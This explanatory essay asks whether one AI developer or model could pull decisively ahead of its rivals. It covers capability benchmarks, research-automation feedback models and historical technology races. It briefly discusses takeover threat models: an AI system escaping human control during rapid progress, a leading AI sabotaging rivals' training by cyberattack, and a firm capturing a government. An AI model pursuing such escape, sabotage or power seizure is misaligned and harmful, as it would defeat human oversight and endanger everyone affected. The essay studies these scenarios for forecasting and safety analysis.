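# Will one AI model end up far ahead of all its rivals? The arguments, the data and the forecasts

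## What it would mean for one AI model to be far ahead

A small number of companies and institutes, called developers, train their own large general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in China, Moonshot. The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, and several developers release new models close to it every few months. Some people expect one system eventually to gain a large and lasting lead over all the others, while others expect the developers to stay close together and keep overtaking one another.

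The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* contrasts a unipolar world, in which at the extreme one superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order, with a multipolar world, in which many AI systems, people and institutions cooperate under shared rules. The dangers it lists for a unipolar world include the permanent lock-in of one group's values and the temptation for a rival power to attack before somebody else completes a takeover. In a multipolar world, dangerous biological and cyber tools could spread to many people, and competitors could get stuck in a race that none of them wants. Safety plans also depend on the size of the lead. A developer a year ahead can pause to test its model, but one with a rival three weeks behind risks losing its lead if it does.

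### First place, a large lead and a lasting lead

A model can be the best by a very small margin. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single capability score. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. Each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so it is hard to tell from the scores which of the three is best.

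A lead is the gap, in score or in time, between the best model and the best model from any other developer. The comparison is between developers because one company often holds several of the top places with versions of the same system. There is no agreed number of points that makes a lead large. The size of a lead is also separate from how long it lasts, since a model can be ahead by a wide margin in March and lose first place in June. A developer can stay ahead for years through a series of models that each hold first place only briefly.

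A dominant model is better than all its rivals at most important tasks, by a wide margin, for long enough to matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a much stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, and has argued that fast AI progress could give one project such a lead. No test score measures this advantage, because it depends on how everyone else can respond with their armies, their laws, their control of chips and electricity, and their own AI. A model could lead every test by a wide margin without much changing the balance of world power.

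Forecasts also switch between one model, one company and one country being ahead. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* does so openly. Its unipolar scenarios include both a government nationalising AI companies and a lone AI system escaping everyone's control. Evidence for one kind of lead can be poor evidence for another. If the United States stayed a year ahead of China while three American companies swapped first place every month, the country would have a lasting lead but no model would be dominant.

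### Where capability comes from

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts bit by bit until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. With more compute, a developer can train a bigger model on more data, and the model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve. A scaling law is a formula researchers fit to that curve.

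The training data is text and images at first. Later, developers also have the model attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to a right answer, a method called reinforcement learning. It works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

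Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, little more than a quarter as many. Yet Epoch scores Kimi K2.5 higher, at 148 against 126. Better methods in the strict sense may not explain the whole improvement. Better data probably helped, and so may distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

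Some of these ingredients spread to rivals more easily than others. Chips stay with whoever bought them, but ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so rivals get a finished capability all at once. A lead could widen, however, if AI systems took over the search for better methods and so sped up their own improvement. If they did this on existing hardware and progress became very rapid, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which underlies many predictions of a runaway leader.

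### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. It stops separating the top models once they all come close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks reach this point, called saturation, within years or even months.

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, avoid the ceiling by comparing models with each other. People see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer, and a statistical procedure finds the ratings that best fit the votes. If one model's rating is d points higher, its expected share of the votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). That share is about 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400 points.

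Those percentages are real quantities, but they measure how often a model wins. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a chess player's skill is nearly the same thing as their chance of winning, whereas most work has no opponent. A program that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests need not be a thousand times better at coding. It may just make occasional mistakes less often. Likewise, a slight but consistent difference in quality could produce a lopsided vote.

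The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the source of the scores above. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. Every model m gets a capability C, and every benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for the expected score, as Epoch AI sets it out, is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. A computer fits all the values together. Epoch then stretches the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, like those of the Celsius scale, and GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

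A ten-point ECI lead can look large or small depending on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale but different slopes. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula gives a model at 160 about 96% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 about 99%. The ECI lead is still ten points, but the gap on ARC-AGI has shrunk from 47 percentage points to about four.

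Lewis has a deeper complaint about the ECI, and compares it to IQ. The distances between models depend on the curve that Epoch chose to fit, and other curves of a similar shape can fit benchmark results just as well. The choice of curve hardly affects the order of the models. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals. The index is therefore good evidence of which model is ahead, but weaker evidence of how far ahead it is.

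### Three ways to state a lead

A lead can be measured as a difference in score, a length of time or a ratio of ability. The length of time, called the lag, is how long a follower takes to reach a level the frontier reached earlier. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed frontier closed models by four months on average, or by eight ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so eight points can correspond to four months or to more than eight, depending on which period of progress one uses to convert points into time.

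The usual measure for expressing AI models' abilities as a ratio is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file type in three seconds to speeding up a financial program in eight hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and then ran each AI model about eight times per task. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against task length and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

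The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't imply that the model is reliable. When Kwa and colleagues required success 80% of the time, horizons were four to six times shorter.

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

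Suppose a follower always trails the leader by four months. The leader's horizon is then longer by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). That factor is about 1.5 at the early-2025 pace (2^(4/7)) and about 2.2 at the late-2026 pace (2^(4/3.6)).

| Doubling time | Leader's horizon | Horizon of a follower four months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (early 2025) | 110 minutes | 74 minutes | 1.5 |
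| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 27 hours | 12.5 hours | 2.2 |

The lag is the same in both cases, but the gap in ability has grown. The leader can take on tasks about half an hour longer than the follower can in the first case, and nearly two working days longer in the second. The lag can also shrink while the ratio stays the same. If progress sped up and the follower held the ratio at 1.5, its lag would fall to about two months, and it would appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months.

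The estimated doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons of individual models are less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is as large as the whole gap in the example. But Kwa and colleagues point out that such errors mostly shift all models in the same direction, so a comparison of two models on the same tasks is safer than either model's figure alone.

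It is less clear how big a lead a given ratio between time horizons represents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The relation between difficulty and human time looks steadier at the task lengths that matter in late 2026, but their data stop in May.

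*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real tasks inside two companies, at 80% success. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This comparison concerns the absolute length of the horizons, so the ratio between a leader and a follower could still hold if both fall short by the same factor. If they don't, the ratio from the test suite is a poor guide to their relative value to an employer.

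### Public models and private ones

All these measurements depend on outsiders being able to run the model. METR's chart covers public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the company with the second-best public model may well have the best model overall.

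Release dates can mislead about lags for the same reason. Suppose the follower releases its model four months after the leader releases an equivalent one. If the leader finished its model five months before releasing it and the follower finished its own one month before, the true lag is eight months.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has a private lead, and a leader has most reason to hide the evidence that would best reveal one. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

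### What a claim of dominance has to specify

Anyone who claims that one model dominates, or will, should say whether they are counting private models or only public ones, whether the rivals are other companies or other countries, and which tasks they mean. A model far ahead in programming may be level with its rivals, or behind them, at other tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, because AI ability varies so much with the type of task. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

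A claim that one model is far ahead must also put a number on the margin and the duration. For example, one could claim that for a full year, one company's best public model has a time horizon on software tasks at least ten times that of any other company's. Evidence could refute that claim, whereas "far ahead" alone is too vague to test. The faster progress is, the shorter the lead needed for a tenfold margin. If time horizons double every seven months, rivals must be about 23 months behind, but if they double every 3.6 months, about 12 months is enough.

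## Arguments that AI-driven research would widen a small lead

At either of those rates of progress, a three-month lead falls far short of a tenfold margin. Many people who expect a dominant model think such a small lead could still be enough, because AI systems are doing more and more of AI research. The developer with the best model would then also have the best researchers, and would pull away from its rivals.

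### How three months could become two and a half years

Suppose two developers are alike except that one is three months ahead. The leader is first to train a model that can do everything its human researchers do, and running many copies of that model makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. The follower still depends on people and needs another three months to train an equivalent model. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 3 × 10 = 30 months at the old pace, so its lead has grown from three months of progress to two and a half years.

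The follower then automates its own research and also speeds up tenfold. It is still three months behind, but the gap in ability stops growing, because with a constant lag that gap grows only while progress is accelerating. The lag itself would grow only if something slowed the follower or sped up the leader further, for example if the leader used its earnings to buy most of the new chips.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom

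In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a more extreme version of this idea in a series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that human scientists keep making better tools, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers had. An AI able to rewrite its own design would be different, because each improvement would also improve the system that looks for improvements. He expected such an AI either to stall or to go "FOOM", his term for shooting far past human ability. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely.

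He argued separately that one system would do this alone, because the AI projects of 2008 used such different designs that an improvement to one was of little use to another. Even two copies of the same program, he pointed out, would store what they had learned about an apple in different internal forms. A self-improving system would therefore be the only one to benefit from its improvements and from the further improvements they made possible.

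Hanson asked why nobody expected the same of a company that makes tools. He imagined a firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built a set of computer tools in the 1960s partly to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that making a tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

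Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. The margin tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when earlier wins provide resources for later ones. It tends to be small when information leaks and when competitors share standards that help them use what leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

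Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that getting from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are only about four times as large, had not taken vastly more evolutionary effort. Hanson replied that this was far from enough to show that returns do not diminish.

Neither man's predictions have been entirely right. Leading developers now build on the same basic neural-network design, the transformer, and can train a model on a rival's outputs, so improvements spread more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. But his point about leaks and small insights does not depend on uploading.

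Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether there is one winner or several depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the second project is behind the first. If the transition takes a week and the second project is three months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins. Several projects could go through the transition at the same time if it takes decades, and none need ever be far ahead. Bostrom was unsure how long the transition would take but found days or weeks plausible.

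Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that the transition to powerful AI would be gradual. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already change the world a great deal. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. If that is right, no developer will go from ordinary AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI while its rivals make no progress.

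A gradual transition can still widen a lead. If progress speeds up smoothly to ten times the old pace, a follower that stays three months behind ends up trailing by as much progress as used to take 30 months. Gradual progress does rule out an overnight leap, and it gives rivals and governments time to respond. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argued from history that one project could win even so, but its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later called a key argument "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

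### When each improvement speeds up the next

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a simple model instead of analogies in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what happens once AI does all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later improvement takes more work.

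Their illustration begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, the number of doublings becomes infinite by the eighth month. In reality, physical limits would slow progress at some point, possibly after enormous gains.

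The dividing line is whether the work needed for each doubling more than doubles. Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below one. In the simplest version of the model,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

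Progress can be fast for a while even when *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

Their illustration has only one developer, but it is easy to add a second that starts three months later and is otherwise identical.

| When the follower completes its | Leader's completed doublings, if progress slows | Leader's completed doublings, if progress accelerates |
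|---|---|---|
| first doubling | 2 | 3 |
| second doubling | 2 | 5 |
| third doubling | 3 | 10 |

Automating research is enough to open a gap between the leader and the follower, but the gap keeps widening only if *r* is above one, which means that progress accelerates. The gap then continues to grow long after the follower has automated its own research. If progress slows instead, the follower almost catches up, even if nothing leaks and it has no more chips than the leader.

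Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast a field's human research workforce grew with how fast its software became more efficient. For image recognition, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Its preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition. On this evidence, *r* is probably above one but could plausibly be below it.

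### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the model into a forecast. They start from an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up by less than that because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed number of chips for experiments. A standard economic formula gives a speed-up of about 15 times, and estimates based on interviews with AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8.

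For *r* they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more able models. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, bring it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger machines to test new methods on. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because improvements would become harder to find by 2030. Each step involves judgement, and the result is close to one. Without the initial doubling, the same steps lead to about 0.6, and progress would slow after the first jump.

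Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate a ceiling. They guess that the first AI to automate research would need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Better data and learning methods could then improve on the brain by a factor of 10,000 to ten billion. Together, these leave room for software to improve by six to 16 factors of ten, which would take six to 16 years at recent rates. In the model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there.

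Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. About 60% of runs produced more than three years of progress in under a year, and about 20% produced more than ten. These are years of overall AI progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

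Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated all AI research and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also assume that the developer gets no more chips, which makes their percentages conservative in that respect. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The model contains only one developer, so 60% is not the chance that a leader pulls away. The three-month lead in the example would equal nine months of progress at the old pace if progress became three times as fast, and 30 months if it became ten times as fast. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a tenfold speed-up sustained for a year at only about 20%.

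In the middle case, most of the widening comes from the first jump. Davidson and Houlden's version of the formula has an extra term *p*, which allows for the diminishing returns to parallel work:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

With the middle values, *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. After about seven doublings, *r* falls below one and progress begins to slow. Software progress never gets much faster than the initial eightfold speed-up, which corresponds to a fourfold speed-up in overall progress. A three-month lead would grow to about a year.

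If the transition takes a year or more, a follower three months behind automates its own research while the leader is still partway through the transition, so Bostrom's comparison no longer clearly suggests a single winner.

The outcome of a model like this depends mostly on the size of the first jump, the value of *r* and the distance to the ceiling. The model is not evidence that the conditions for a widening lead will hold. The evidence for *r* comes from human researchers whose supply of chips was growing, and nobody can observe the ceiling in advance.

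### Chips, copying and the ceiling

The example assumed that the follower was an exact copy of the leader, that it was isolated from the leader, and that neither faced a limit on its progress. Relaxing any of these assumptions can shrink the gap. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time, with all progress measured by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Effect on the gap |
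|---|---|---|
| Half of the leader's discoveries leak at once | The follower moves at 1 + 5 = 6 times the old pace and automates its research after two weeks | It peaks at 5 months instead of 30 |
| The follower has twice the computing power | Once automated, it moves at about 15 times the old pace against the leader's 10 | It closes about 6 months after the follower automates |
| Software reaches a ceiling six years of progress above the starting point | The leader arrives after 7.2 months and the follower after 10.2 | It stays at 30 months for about 4 months, then closes |

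The figure of 15 for the follower with more computing power comes from Davidson and Houlden's middle values. In their formula, doubling the chips for both AI researchers and experiments makes research 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. An advantage in chips can therefore outweigh an earlier start, if the follower stays in the race through several months at a large disadvantage. If both developers reach the ceiling, their software is equally good, and whoever has more chips is ahead.

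The most serious objection is that experiments could become a bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a factor of ten in algorithmic progress, which is about a year of overall progress at recent rates. If they are right, the leader in the example would reach that limit in five weeks, long before the follower had automated anything, and the gap would never reach two and a half years.

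Davidson and Houlden give experiments half the weight in research, but they assume that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it can't, the number of experiments limits the pace of research, and beyond a certain point extra AI researchers add almost nothing.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to be only about 40% slower, which suggests that researchers can get by with much less. But these answers are opinions about a tenfold cut, and full automation would leave each automated researcher with far less than a tenth of the computing power a human researcher has now.

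Followers also use AI for their own research. Using their own weaker models doesn't help them catch up, because the leader had equally good models three months earlier. Renting the leader's best model would help, but the leader can stop selling it. AI assistance before full automation does make the final jump smaller, because earlier models will have found many of the easy improvements by the time an AI can do all the research. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI help builds up gradually, and their main conclusion still held.

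Copying could do more to narrow the gap. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a follower can train on the answers of a leader's public model, and that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model. On a five-level security scale, the companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the best-equipped states.

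A leader can defend itself against imitation by keeping its best models private, although theft would still be possible. But a stolen model would go out of date quickly. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before, a copy would fall behind in about a month by what used to be ten months of progress. To keep up, the thief must either steal repeatedly or have enough chips and skill to run its own automated research with the stolen model.

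### From a lead to domination

Even a large and lasting gap in ability might not give the leader power over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15 but have no decisive strategic advantage over one whose AI is at level 29. The size of the lead would then matter more than who reached a given level first. Supporters of a race to build the most advanced AI often seem to assume instead that whoever reaches a certain level gains such an advantage over everyone below it.

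The lead needed for military dominance may be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will bring military dominance quickly. In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which better software alone doesn't build. The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. A country that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them.

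A software explosion might not help the leader either. To have a decisive advantage, a government or company must stay in control of its own AI, and very rapid progress makes losing control more likely. If that happened, one AI system could be far ahead of all others without any human group being dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard these arguments as conclusive. They call it an open question whether anyone could get a large enough lead, and accept that AI might help developers protect themselves against theft and sabotage.

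In the example, the leader ends up 30 months of progress ahead. About three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from o3, so this is a very large difference in ability. But the follower is still only three months behind. The leader would have about that long to turn its better software into power that the follower could not match. Most weapons take longer than that to build in quantity, but a cyberattack needs no factories. If the leader's AI could break into the follower's computers and keep its training from finishing, the three-month lag could become permanent. The attack's success would depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows.

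## Leads and catch-up in earlier technologies

The three-month lag in that example was an assumption. Past technology races give some evidence of how far apart rivals usually are and what determines whether the second one catches up.

### Six Cold War races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed the years when countries first acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The lags are his rough estimates of the time between the first country and the second.

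| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
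| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought from the US) |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom concluded that in strategically important technologies, rivals typically lag the leader by a few months to a few years. Lags used to be much longer. China kept silk-making to itself for more than 2,000 years, and Europeans took over a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain.

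The follower often had spies or published information to draw on, and the leader's success proved that the technology was possible. Others can also come up with a secret idea on their own. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

Some of the lags depend on what counts as the same technology. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb ends with a Soviet test in 1955. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, and counting that test would cut the lag to about nine months. For missiles, Bostrom used the dates of deployment, which put the United States first. But the Soviet Union carried out the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, which Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) dates to August 1957.

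All six races were between the same two superpowers, both willing to spend enormous sums to keep up. Other countries followed much later. The lags therefore show how quickly a rich and determined rival can catch up. They are a better guide to a contest between the United States and China, or between the largest AI companies, than to the prospects of a small firm.

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in that time, or could have gained one by building up its arsenal and threatening to strike first, but it never tried. In an online reading group's discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one member thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most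 of its industry and much of its territory to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do the same. Christiano doubted that a company could dominate the world by becoming rich, because governments would probably seize its assets first.

### Would a shorter lead be enough if progress were faster?

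In a 2019 article for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo considered much longer leads. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have beaten the world's combined forces of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane was no match for one built 30 years later. No great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others, so they kept one another in check.

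He then supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. Thirty years of progress would then take between about four months and three years, so a lead of that length might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a company could keep its lead because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and because investors would support it for years while it kept its inventions to itself. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual.

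In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He had confused the number of ideas that only the leader has with the time its rivals would need to match them. If each developer gains ten ideas a year, a leader with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If everyone then gains ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. Kokotajlo's argument requires a lead of three years, which would take 300 secret ideas at the faster rate.

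A leader's stock of secret ideas would grow as research sped up, but perhaps not by enough to preserve its lead in time. If every developer relies only on its own ideas, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. He then supposes that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

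This brought Kokotajlo to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least for a world where many groups contribute to progress. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if it lasted, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the transition would probably get far enough ahead. He pictured such a company taking over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism made more effective by its technology, rather than by war.

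Kokotajlo is more confident in the 30-year figure than the evidence justifies. He based it on his general impression of military history, and he wrote that he was no historian. An army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would also have trouble finding enough fuel and spare parts for its tanks and planes. If the true figure were 60 years, the leads he considers sufficient would have to be twice as long.

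### Sudden jumps

A developer could also get far ahead through a single breakthrough. To find out how often technologies improve suddenly, researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas for their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they extended until 2020. They measured a jump by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

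If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged by eye whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend, because sparse or noisy data can easily make a record seem early.

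Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and clear, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

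These numbers probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. They collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). About a third of the trends they studied had a large, clear jump.

A technology can also jump far ahead of its trend without giving its maker a long lead over rivals. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the trend, but the United States was only four years ahead of the Soviet Union. Measured by how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend, yet the two superpowers deployed theirs about four months apart. Some jumps gave their makers no advantage. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost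 money for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

The two AI trends in the study had no jump of ten years or more. Ratings of the best chess program rose very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network known for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. This is weak evidence against a sudden lead, because ten years is a very high bar for AI. A model three years ahead of its rivals would be dominant by most standards, but the study would not have counted the advance that produced that lead.

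Jumps may matter more for the progress that follows them. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a developer that makes a breakthrough could have more easy gains ahead, but so could any rival that learns how the breakthrough works.

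### Why some companies stay ahead

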